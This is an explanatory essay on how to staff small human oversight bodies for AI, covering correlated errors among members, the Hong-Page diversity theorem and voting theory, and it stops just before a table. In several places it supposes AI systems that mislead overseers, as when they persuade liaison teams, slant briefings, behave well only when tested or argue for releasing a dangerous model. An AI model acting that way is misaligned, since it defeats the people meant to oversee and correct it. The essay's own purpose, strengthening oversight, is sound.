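# How to compose small human oversight bodies for powerful AI systems

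## What an oversight body has to do, and why its composition matters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people watch what an AI system does and step in when it threatens to cause harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Individual operators do much of this work, as when a radiologist checks an AI tool's reading of a scan. Groups often make larger decisions, such as whether a company should release a powerful new model. An oversight body is a small group with a formal duty to judge an AI system or its developer, and with power to approve, delay, veto or advise. Company boards, internal safety committees and government panels can all serve as oversight bodies.

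An oversight body's composition includes how many members it has, what they know, how differently they think, and who appoints and pays them. Composition matters because it affects whether members catch each other's mistakes or all make the same ones, which depends largely on how correlated their errors are.

### Four jobs

An oversight body may have to find problems, estimate risks, make a yes-or-no decision and talk with the AI system. Different qualities help members do each of these jobs well.

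To find problems, an oversight body has to search for flaws that nobody has yet listed, and to keep searching throughout a system's life. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes audits before release, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents. A flaw is found if even one member notices it. Suppose each of five members independently has a 30% chance of noticing some dangerous behaviour. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five rely on the same set of tests, so that they notice or miss the behaviour together, the chance stays at 30%. A body is therefore more likely to find problems if its members have different training and use different tools.

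Estimating a risk means putting a number on it, such as the probability that a model would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack within a year. No single discovery settles that number, so the group averages its members' estimates. This works best when the estimates are close to the truth and miss it in different directions, because some of the errors then cancel. Skill with probabilities matters a lot here, and an engineer who knows the system thoroughly may lack it.

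A release decision also requires a value judgement about how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and it usually needs a majority. If each of the same five members has a 30% chance of noticing the dangerous behaviour, the chance that three or more notice it for themselves is only about 16%. So in most cases where somebody has noticed the problem, that person must convince colleagues who have not. The deciding members need to be able to follow an argument from outside their own field, and to vote against a release when a delay is expensive.

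A liaison team talks to the AI system, or to its developer, on behalf of those who decide. Experiments have found that AI systems can shift people's beliefs in conversation, so the team's members need some resistance to persuasive arguments for false conclusions. They also need to report accurately, because the rest of the body learns about the conversation only through them. If the system misleads the team, it also misleads the rest of the body.

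*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The paper mainly concerns people who supervise a system while it runs, so the loop has no separate step for conversation, but its account of monitoring is also useful for committees. Overseers collect cues until the evidence warrants action, and they fail if cues are unavailable, overlooked or misread. A member with an unusual background can help a committee notice cues and interpret them correctly, but no choice of members can make up for information that the developer withholds.

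One person can hold several of these jobs, but the duties can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personnel manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI tool that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. A head of product who sits on a release committee is in a similar position.

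### Why the bodies are small

Secrecy is one reason to keep an oversight body small. An unreleased model's weaknesses and dangerous abilities are valuable to competitors and attackers, and each new member is another possible leak. A large group also takes longer to brief and convene, while Gaube and colleagues point to shorter cycles between development and deployment. Expertise is scarce as well. Many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, so a search for able members can easily lead to people from the organisation under review.

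Small groups also make it easier to see who is answerable for a decision. Responsibility can diffuse even between two people. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their planning template to an AI hiring system with two designated overseers.

One drawback of a small body is that it has room for fewer kinds of expertise. Gaube and colleagues found that filling in the same template well required people who work with the system every day, technical specialists, and people versed in AI governance and ethics. Including all of these groups quickly fills five seats. Each member's mistakes also have more effect on the outcome. If a body of five decides by simple majority, a company that wants a favourable verdict has to win over only three people.

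### Ability, diversity and two kinds of independence

Research on groups uses four ideas that ordinary speech tends to run together.

Ability is how often a person judges questions of a given kind correctly when working alone. A mechanic who correctly diagnoses the fault in nine cars out of ten has high ability with cars but may have very little with boilers. This difference matters for AI oversight because a brilliant machine-learning researcher may be an ordinary judge of biological risk.

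Cognitive diversity means that members bring different information, methods and ways of framing a problem. Someone viewing a house might bring a builder, who looks at the roof, and a friend from the same street, who knows that the cellar floods. Demographic diversity is different, because two people who differ in age, sex and nationality may still look at a model in much the same way if they took the same degree and read the same journals.

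Independence of judgement is the degree to which one member's error does not make another member's error more likely. Two friends who separately estimate a driving time from the same map application will both be wrong if the application has missed a closed road. Correlated errors are mistakes that members share because they rely on the same source, method or persuader. Such errors are normal, and *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) lists some everyday causes: people watch the same news, browse the same websites and have the same cognitive biases. Discussion can add to the problem. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), members who can see each other's predictions make more similar predictions, and the group's performance can fall.

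Institutional independence means that the overseen party does not control the overseers' appointment, pay, dismissal or access to information. If the seller of a house chooses and pays the surveyor, the surveyor has little institutional independence, even if they are honest.

Members of an oversight body can be independent of the company without being independent of one another, and the reverse is also possible. Five professors on public salaries have no obligation to the company, but if they all work from its safety report, they will share any errors it contains. Two employees who test a model by unrelated methods may make separate mistakes, but their employer can dismiss both.

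### Five readers of one briefing

The cost of correlated error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each of n members judges correctly with the same probability a, and that the errors of any two members have the same correlation ρ. This number is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the members always err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) works through the case for panels of AI judges, but the algebra holds for people too. The share of members who err varies from question to question, with variance

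a(1 − a)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With unrelated errors the square bracket equals 1, and the variance shrinks in proportion to n. With correlated errors the bracket grows along with n and eats up most of the gain. One can then ask how many members with unrelated errors would produce the same variance. The answer is the effective number of members:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
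|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 1.22 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.95 | 1.88 | 1.23 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation ρ between members' errors is 0.8, five members are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and ten more add almost nothing. A body of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent members. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

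*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) offers a way to work out whether 0.8 is a realistic figure for people who have read the same briefing. In the classical theory of voting, each juror receives a separate, imperfect signal about the truth. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth shapes a shared body of evidence, and only that evidence shapes the votes. In their example, an outsider who knows that a defendant is guilty and hears that ten jurors have voted to acquit will infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably acquit too.

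If a briefing points to the right answer 70% of the time and each member reads it correctly 90% of the time, then by their formula one member alone is right 66% of the time. A majority of five members who share the briefing is right 70% of the time, while five equally accurate members with unrelated errors would be right 78% of the time. The correlation between the readers' errors is about 0.6, which makes the five equivalent to roughly one and a half independent members. If the members interpret the briefing correctly 95% of the time, they also follow it more often when it is misleading, so the correlation rises to 0.78 and the five are equivalent to 1.2 independent members.

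Adding members cannot raise the body's accuracy above 70%, because it only brings the body closer to a perfect reading of the briefing. If the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous vote leaves an observer only about 70% confident, whether the body has five members or five thousand. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) illustrates how much shared influence increases false agreement, using simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions when they share no influence, but about once in 66 when a moderate common factor affects their judgements (a correlation of 0.5 in the underlying scores).

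These models don't account for a member who distrusts the briefing and consults an outside tester. The second body of evidence this provides is worth more than several extra people reading the same briefing. The models also assume that the briefing's reliability is fixed, but a developer or an AI system with a stake in the outcome may write a briefing that is most misleading on the most important decisions.

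### Conditions for effective oversight

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss what makes human oversight effective. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), lists four conditions that Sterz and colleagues had defined the year before. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. Causal power is the ability to change something, which a stop button that does not work only appears to provide. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a very dull task can destroy. Fitting intentions means the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

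A body's composition most affects its knowledge and intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that physicians with long experience of a disease are better placed to see when an AI system has misdiagnosed it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that the designers of an overseer's software may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, which leaves that problem to whoever appoints the members. Self-control depends partly on selection, since conscientious people stay attentive to a task for longer, and partly on workload and deadlines. Power comes mostly from the body's charter, so recruiting more distinguished members does not give an advisory panel a veto.

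Sterz and colleagues wrote their definition for one person. They argued for it from theories of moral responsibility and did not test it by comparing overseers who meet it with overseers who don't. The definition is harder to apply to a committee, because different members may meet different conditions. If the technical adviser has the knowledge, the chair has the power and the outside member has the best intentions, each condition may be met by someone while nobody meets all four.

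### Why members often cannot check the answer

Knowledge is the hardest of these conditions to meet when the system is very capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described AI that matched or surpassed human experts in a growing number of domains. A year later, the strongest public systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Leading developers also have stronger, unreleased models.

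Some of this work is easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, but no such test shows whether a model is safe to release. A member may be unable to follow the technical case, or may need weeks of study that the timetable does not allow. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Gaube and colleagues add that people who rely on AI can lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

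Members will be tempted to ask other AI systems for a second opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such opinions are. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

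Human panels did better in Kohli's data. Ten labels drawn from the pool of annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But the annotators worked separately, so these figures probably overstate the independence of a committee whose members share briefings and meals. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the task is very different from a release decision. The result still gives good reason to doubt that three AI products from three companies would provide three independent opinions.

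### How strong the evidence is

Hardly any studies have varied the membership of a committee dealing with a persuasive AI system, so the evidence on composition comes mostly from other settings. It differs a good deal in strength. Mathematical results are certain given their assumptions, but a real committee may not satisfy them. Laboratory experiments can show that a change in a group caused a change in its performance, but they usually involve strangers, short tasks and low stakes. Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on estimating risks because they score many judgements against what later happened. However, their questions have clear answers within months or a few years, and the subject of a forecast rarely tries to persuade the forecasters.

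Juries and expert panels make decisions with real consequences, but researchers often have no independent record of the right verdict and cannot randomly assign cases to panels. Auditors, inspectors and negotiators face people with a motive to mislead them, which makes them closer to the AI case than most laboratory groups, but those people are seldom much more capable than the inspectors. Experiments with persuasive AI test the relevant kind of persuader, but mainly on individuals who are not making decisions for anyone else. The bodies that already oversee AI companies provide the most direct evidence, but it is in some ways the weakest because there are few such bodies, much of their work is confidential, and no one can rerun a release decision with different members.

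## What the diversity-versus-ability theorem proves and what it does not

The best-known mathematical argument about ability and cognitive diversity appears in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which Hong and Page published in 2004. They proved a theorem and ran a computer simulation, and concluded that a team picked at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers can beat a team of the pool's best performers, which they summarized as "diversity trumps ability". In his 2007 book, *The Difference*, Page wrote that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

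The slogan has been used to support a proposed diversity requirement at the University of California, Los Angeles, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court about diversity in the armed forces (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019, *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*). The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses it to argue that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. *Diversity and Democracy*, by Holman, Berger and colleagues, criticises this application.

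Someone filling five seats on an oversight body would be mistaken to stop looking for the ablest candidates because of the slogan. The research behind it does contain some useful results about small groups, mostly from the simulation and its later variants rather than from the theorem.

### The theorem and its assumptions

In the theorem, a problem is a finite set of possible answers, called states. Each state x has a value V(x), and the task is to find the state with the highest value, x*. A solver is a rule φ that starts from any state x and stops at some state φ(x). The rule combines a perspective, which is how the solver represents the possible answers, with a heuristic, which is how it searches through them. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes the two. A solver's ability is the average value of the states where it stops, across all starting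 states.

Hong and Page stated some of their assumptions and left others implicit. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets them all out:

- All solvers share one value function, so they never disagree about which of two states is better.
- Only one state has the highest value.
- The value function is one-to-one, meaning that no two states have the same value.
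- No solver ever makes things worse: V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x.
- A solver gains nothing from a second attempt: φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult, in the sense that every solver misses x* from at least one starting state.
- The pool is diverse, in the sense that for every state except x* there is a solver that moves away from it.
- One solver has a higher average than any other.
- Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can move.
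- There are unlimited identical copies of every solver.
- Whoever picks the groups can make them as large as necessary and can pick the same type of solver many times.

Solvers are then drawn at random, with every type having some chance of selection. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group made up of the N₁ best performers from a separate draw of N.

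Even the assumptions that look like technicalities are necessary. Hong and Page's original statement left out the one-to-one condition, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson published a counterexample in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). If states b and c have equal value, one solver can move the group from b to c while another moves it back to b. Both solvers satisfy the diversity assumption because each moves away from a state where others get stuck, but neither improves anything. Grim and colleagues point out that Page's 2007 book had already added a condition that deals with the problem.

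The theorem also requires a single best solver. Hong and Page wrote that there will be only one if the value function is one-to-one and all starting states are equally likely. Romaniega disproves this with a case in which two solvers tie for the highest average and together reach x* from every start, so no group can beat them. An appointments panel with two equally strong candidates whose skills complement each other would be in much the same position.

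### Three solvers and four states

Romaniega gives a small example that satisfies all the assumptions. The states a, b, c and d have values from ¼ to 1, and the table shows where each of three solvers stops.

| Starting state | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ¼ | b | a | b |
| b | ½ | b | c | b |
| c | ¾ | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If all four starting states are equally likely, solver 1 averages (½ + ½ + 1 + 1)/4 = ¾, or 12/16. Solvers 2 and 3 average 11/16 each. Solver 1 performs best, but it gets stuck at b. So would fifty copies of it, because each copy tries exactly what the others have tried.

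Adding solver 2 fixes this. From a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves from b to c, and solver 1 moves from c to d. The pair reaches d from every starting state, so adding solver 3 would not improve the result. If solver 3 had joined solver 1 instead, the pair would still get stuck at b and still average ¾. Solvers 2 and 3 score the same alone, so a test of individual ability could not show which of them to recruit. The choice depends on whether a candidate can make progress where the best performer stops.

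The table contradicts Romaniega's claim that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it. Solvers 2 and 3 together get from a to b to c, so they finish at c unless they start at d. Their average is 13/16, slightly better than solver 1's 12/16. The two weaker solvers therefore beat the best one on average, although they find the best answer only when they start with it.

### The proof, and why it needs so many copies

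Thompson explains the idea of the proof with a die. Each of the six faces represents a type of solver, and type 1 is the best. A group formed from 50 throws will almost certainly contain all six types (the chance is about 99.9%), and the assumptions guarantee that all six types together always reach x*. If the best 50 solvers are instead selected from 10,000 throws, they will all be copies of type 1, because type 1 will have come up far more than 50 times. Fifty copies do no better than a single copy, which sometimes misses x*, so the random group beats the selected group.

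Thompson writes that to apply the theorem to hiring, an employer would need to clone every applicant many times and want a staff of tens of thousands. An oversight body may have five or six seats. If six members are drawn at random from six equally likely types, all six types appear only about 1.5% of the time, and the theorem does not show how a group with some types missing would perform.

The assumption about copies also implies, oddly, that a hundred copies of one person would achieve no more than that person alone, since each copy picks up where the last one stopped and has nothing to add. Romaniega imagines using a magic wand to make a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a famous open problem. They would presumably divide up the work and get further than one Tao.

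Thompson concludes that the theorem, once corrected, is trivial. Romaniega supports this with a version that needs no copies and no probability: all the solvers in the pool together do better than the best solver alone. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, which imply that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails. They also imply that a large enough random group always finds the right answer and always agrees on it. So if a committee sometimes ends in disagreement, at least one of the assumptions does not hold for it.

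Hong and Page illustrate their theorem with an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants and must choose between 20 high scorers and 20 people selected at random. This example suggests a much stronger result than the theorem proves. Romaniega objects that the theorem instead compares many copies of one imperfect best performer with a group large enough to contain everyone needed to outdo that person.

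Page replied to Thompson in 2015, and Daniel Kuehn did so in 2017. Grim and colleagues judge that Page's reply shows the missing condition is easy to work around, and that Kuehn's shows Thompson's other points do little harm to the way political theorists use the result. Even if the theorem is trivial, it can still be true and worth knowing. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but point out that the theorem establishes only that some large enough numbers exist, so it gives no practical guidance on how to weigh diversity against ability in a group of a given size.

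### The simulation

Hong and Page's simulation is closer to a real committee than their theorem is, because its best performers are different solvers and not copies of one. The simulation is also separate evidence from the theorem because, as Thompson points out, it generally breaks the theorem's diversity assumption. Every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point if the highest is too far away to reach in one jump.

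In the set-up Grim and colleagues describe, the landscape is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random whole-number height between 1 and 100. Higher points stand for better answers. A solver is an ordered list of three different whole numbers between 1 and 12, which makes 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers.

Suppose the solver (3, 7, 12) starts at point 112, at height 80. It checks point 115, three steps along, and moves there if that point is higher. Otherwise it stays put. From wherever it is, it then checks the point seven steps on, then twelve, then three again, and so on. It stops when none of the three jumps leads to a higher point. The solver's score is the average height at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

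The solvers in a group take turns, each going as far as it can from where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher point. The simulation compares a group of the highest individual scorers with the same number of solvers picked at random.

Grim and colleagues ran this on 1,000 random landscapes with groups of nine. The nine best performers reached an average height of 92.53, and the nine random solvers reached 94.82. That gap is only about 2%, but the random group did better on 97.6% of the landscapes. Wallrich (2022) rebuilt the simulation in open code and reported, in the paper's title, that the diverse groups win "most of the time".

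The best performers lose because they are so alike. On one landscape that Grim and colleagues list, the numbers 4 and 12 appear in all nine of the best solvers, and the nine have only five different numbers in total. If one member of such a group gets stuck at a point, most of the others probably will too. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes the opposite tendency in diverse groups. Their members search in many directions, many of them unproductive, but are less likely to get stuck in the same place at the same time.

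### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity, since computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm. Hong and Page had measured how diverse two solvers are by counting the positions in which their lists differ. If this kind of diversity explained the random group's success, a group with the highest possible diversity score should do even better. Thompson built several such groups of ten, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson also considers the label "diversity" arbitrary, because one could call the same quantity "hostility" and conclude that organisations should recruit people who dislike each other.

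Thompson's test was good, but Hong and Page measured diversity poorly. They counted (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as maximally different solvers, although both use the same three jumps. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer argued against Thompson's reading that diverse groups do beat random ones when diversity is measured in some other ways. The relevant measure here is coverage, the number of different jumps the members have between them. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, built groups for coverage by picking one solver at random and then avoiding jumps that earlier members already had. These groups clearly outperformed random ones.

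Thompson's critics are right here, but their answer also changes the practical lesson, because it favours deliberate selection over a lottery. There are 12 possible jumps and each solver has three, so four carefully chosen solvers can cover them all. Ten solvers drawn at random cover all 12 slightly less than half the time. A small body therefore has good reason to check what each candidate would add to the methods its other members already bring.

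### Expertise that carries over to new problems

Grim and colleagues defend the simulation against Thompson, but they reject the slogan because they object to the word "ability". Ability should carry over to similar problems, so an expert on the fuel economy of this year's cars should also do well with next year's. On Hong and Page's landscapes, where every height is random, a solver's success on one landscape barely predicts its success on the next. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, a longer preprint of the same work by Grim, Singer and colleagues, puts the correlation at about 0.16. They suggest that many of the best performers are just lucky to have numbers that suit one particular landscape.

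They therefore built smoother landscapes, on which nearby points have similar heights. At a smoothness of 4, for example, the program assigns random heights to points that are on average four steps apart and joins them with straight slopes. A solver that does well on one of these landscapes tends to do well on another. The correlation between a solver's scores on two landscapes jumps to 0.89 at a smoothness of 1 and reaches 0.98 at a smoothness of 4. The best solvers also begin to follow a pattern. Nearly all of them contain the number 1, which lets them climb a slope step by step, and at higher smoothness nearly all contain 12, which gives them the best chance of jumping across a valley.

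With nine members and the original 12 jumps, random groups outperform groups of the best performers only up to a smoothness of about 4. Above that, the best performers do better by a small but steady margin. At a smoothness of 6, they average 0.760 and random groups average 0.756, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

Grim and colleagues suggest that diverse groups do better roughly where the best performers aren't really experts, but this is only partly right. At smoothness levels between 1 and 3, success on one landscape predicts success on another very well, yet random groups still do better than groups of the best performers. The best performers there have real ability, but their approaches overlap too much.

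Diversity regains its advantage when the pool of possible jumps grows. At a smoothness of 8, the best performers win if solvers draw their numbers from 1 to 12, but random groups win if the numbers run from 1 to 24. As a rough rule, Grim and colleagues found that random groups win when the largest available jump is at least three times the smoothness. They interpret the pool as the methods people have for tackling a problem. On that reading, a mature field with a few standard techniques should rely on its best practitioners, while a field with many rival techniques should choose more widely. Nobody has measured the smoothness of the problems an oversight body faces, so the model cannot show which side of this threshold they fall on, even though the evaluation of advanced AI may seem to be a field with many rival techniques.

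### Groups that try nearly everything

Reijula and Kuorikoski offer a less flattering explanation of the original result. In their account, random groups of ten do well because they can usually try almost every possible jump. They calculated that nearly half of these groups contain all 12 jumps, and only 13% lack more than two. No selection of experts can compete with that, however good their methods are, and no real committee is likely to have access to nearly every existing method.

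This criticism is fair for the original settings, but it doesn't account for all the later findings. When the numbers run from 1 to 24, nine random solvers together have only about 17 of the 24 jumps on average. Grim and colleagues found that they still outperformed the best performers at a smoothness of 8. Broad coverage can therefore be enough, even when many jumps are missing.

To test ability more fairly, Reijula and Kuorikoski added a "stairway" to the random landscape, a series of rising points that a solver can climb only with a particular combination of jumps. They had introduced the idea in *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2021). A stairway that needs only a few different jumps represents a simpler task. On these landscapes, groups of the best performers clearly outperformed random groups when the group was small and the task was simple. Random groups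 did slightly better when the group was large and the task needed many different jumps.

They also tested a model that Hong and Page had introduced in 2001. In it, a problem is a string of yes-or-no choices, and each solver can flip certain combinations of them. They found no systematic difference between random and high-ability groups once they varied the starting point and the order of the flips. This is weak evidence against diversity because solvers in this model can explore very little. If a solver flips combination A, then B, then A again, the two A's cancel out, leaving only the effect of B. A solver with four such moves can reach only 16 answers, which may be a tiny fraction of the total.

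### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Romaniega proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem in a similar framework, which shows how much depends on the choice of assumptions. The theorem needs no copies, and it allows members to disagree, so one member can counter another's suggestion and leave the group deadlocked. Every member of the ability group keeps the current answer or improves it. For some states, all of them know the same solution, and for the rest, only one member has a distinctive suggestion. The diversity group has someone with a different suggestion for almost every state, but it has slightly less ability, by the smallest amount the model allows, and the ability group does better.

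This theorem is useful because it identifies the assumption on which the two results depend, though Romaniega does not claim that it describes society any better than Hong and Page's does. In Hong and Page's model, a member with strange ideas can do no harm, because everyone recognises a worse answer and the group never adopts one. If members can lead the group to a worse answer or block a better one, each additional viewpoint brings a risk as well as a possible benefit. To get the benefit, an oversight body needs some way to test unusual suggestions before acting on them.

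### Small groups, mixed groups and simultaneous proposals

Grim and colleagues repeated their simulations with groups of three, six and nine. The best performers did better relative to random solvers as groups got smaller. Reijula and Kuorikoski saw the same pattern on their stairway landscapes, where the best performers' advantage shrank as groups grew and disappeared above about ten members.

The number of different jumps a group has explains most of this. A random solver lacks any given jump with probability 9/12, so a random group of g solvers has on average 12 × (1 − 0.75^g) different jumps.

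| Members in a random group | Average number of different jumps, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 11.8 |

Three random members together lack about five of the 12 jumps, and the missing ones may be the most useful. Nine random members together lack about one. A group of the best performers gains less from extra members because they mostly bring jumps the group already has.

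Extra members also usually bring diminishing returns. Reijula and Kuorikoski gave each solver a single move in their version of the yes-or-no model and checked how often a new member contributed more than the previous one. This happened 23% of the time in groups of three and 12% in groups of eight. A body should not count on a sixth or seventh member to supply what the group lacks, though this can occasionally happen.

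An appointments panel can combine top scorers with people picked at random. Grim and colleagues also tested mixed groups of nine in their preprint. In a relay on landscapes with a smoothness above 8, performance rose as best performers replaced random solvers, until the group had seven or eight best performers. Groups made up entirely of best performers did worse than those with one or two random members.

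Grim and colleagues also tested what they call a tournament, in which all the members search from the same point at once. The group moves to the highest point that anyone has found, and everybody searches again from there. They found that the choice between a relay and a tournament mattered a great deal, although Hong and Page had reported that it did not seem to. Tournaments generally favoured random groups, and in the tests with 12 jumps every mixed group did better than both the all-expert and the all-random group. The best results came from groups with three or four best performers out of nine.

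This is probably because duplication hurts a group more when its members make proposals simultaneously. Similar experts who start from the same point tend to propose the same few moves, so most of them add nothing in that round. In a relay, each expert at least starts from a new place.

The same proportion in a body of five would be two top specialists and three people with different methods. That may be too few specialists, because smaller groups favour the best performers and the mixed-group results are for groups of nine. The charts also rescale the scores from 0 for the worst group at each smoothness to 1 for the best, which makes small differences look large. Where Grim and colleagues give unscaled scores, the differences are a few per cent at most. The finding that some mixture beats either extreme is more dependable than any exact ratio.

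Other models complicate the case for simultaneous proposals. A group that always adopts the best available suggestion may settle too soon. In simulations by Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, solvers who each followed a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform solvers who always followed the best one they knew. In Reijula's *Group problem solving*, fewer connections between members preserve their differences but slow the spread of good solutions, and partly isolated groups within a community may offer a compromise. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared people who built on each other's work in sequence with people who worked separately and then selected the best result. The better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

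These results give some support to having each member of a small oversight body look for flaws separately before hearing what the others have found. They don't support any particular way of combining the findings afterwards.

### Searching for flaws and voting on a release

In all the models described so far, except Romaniega's theorem with disagreement, a group searches for an answer it will recognise. This reasonably describes how an oversight body finds problems. A tester who discovers a way to make an AI system give dangerous instructions can show colleagues that it works. Since one success is enough, a person with an unusual method that fails nine times out of ten may still deserve a seat, as long as the failures do little harm beyond the time they take.

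The comparison is weaker for flaws that are hard to demonstrate. A member may suspect, but be unable to prove, that a system behaves well only because it has detected a test. Colleagues must judge the suspicion and may reject it even if it is correct. This problem never arises in the simulation, because every solver can measure the exact height of any point it reaches.

A vote on a release fits the theorem's model even less well. Members can't look up the values of "release" and "delay" and compare them, and they may not learn for years which was better. They may also disagree about how much danger is acceptable, whereas Hong and Page's solvers all have the same goal. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity*, a 2025 simulation study, found that scientists with different standards can, under certain conditions, reach more satisfying results than scientists who share the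 same ones. Hong and Page's theorem can't show when this will happen, because it assumes shared standards.

In the relay, the whole group adopts any improvement that one solver finds, but a committee member who alone has an insight must still persuade a majority. Yes-or-no decisions therefore need separate models. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated choices between two options and found that some conditions favoured diversity and others favoured ability.

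Finally, nobody in these models wants the group to get the answer wrong. The landscape stays fixed throughout the search, whereas a developer with a launch date, or a persuasive AI system with its own aim, could make a bad option look good. Under the tournament rule, if one member came back with a false but impressive proposal, everyone would move to it and start the next round from there. More diverse members would help only if some of them could check the proposal independently, and none of these simulations includes the deception or the check.

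## What voting theory says about size and shared influence

Voting theorists study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a model. They calculate how often a majority picks the correct option, given how often each member would pick it alone and what the members have in common. Their results apply only if one option is correct by some agreed standard. For example, a body might agree that delay is correct if the model would raise the risk of a serious cyberattack by more than a stated amount.

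### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these results in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it. The result applies when an odd number of people decide between two options by simple majority, and each person has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, independently of the others. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

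If each member alone is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five 83.7%, and a majority of nine 90.1%. The gains shrink as the group grows. Going from three members to five adds about 5 percentage points, while going from 13 to 15 adds about 1. If members are right less than half the time, each enlargement makes the majority less accurate.

The assumption of equal ability matters a good deal when a body recruits, because the best candidates usually join first. Suppose a body whose members are right with probability p adds two people who are right with probability r. The newcomers can change the result only when the existing members are split by a single vote. They help if both are right when the old majority was wrong, and they do harm if both are wrong when it was right. Working this through, the newcomers improve the body only if

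r/(1 − r) > √(p/(1 − p)).

If a body's existing members are right 70% of the time, adding two people makes it more accurate only if the newcomers are right more than 60.4% of the time, whatever the body's size. If the existing members are right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to 75%. Adding two people who are right 55% of the time to a body of five members who are right 70% of the time would lower its accuracy from 83.7% to 81.4%, even though each newcomer does better than a coin toss.

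Members' judgements can also get worse as a body grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in large groups may feel less responsible and put less effort into their judgements, so some finite size could be best. The theorem also assumes that members vote for what they believe, but they can have strategic reasons not to, especially under a unanimity rule.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because members so often share sources. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but shared sources still link the votes.

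### An AI that argues for the wrong option

In 1989, Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced a simple model of a shared adviser. Each voter follows an outside source, called the opinion leader, with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. The opinion leader can represent an AI system that argues for the wrong option, such as releasing a dangerous model. A member then votes correctly only if they disregard the AI and judge correctly, which happens with probability p(1 − π). The table shows how often the majority is right if p is 0.7 and each member follows the AI independently of the others.

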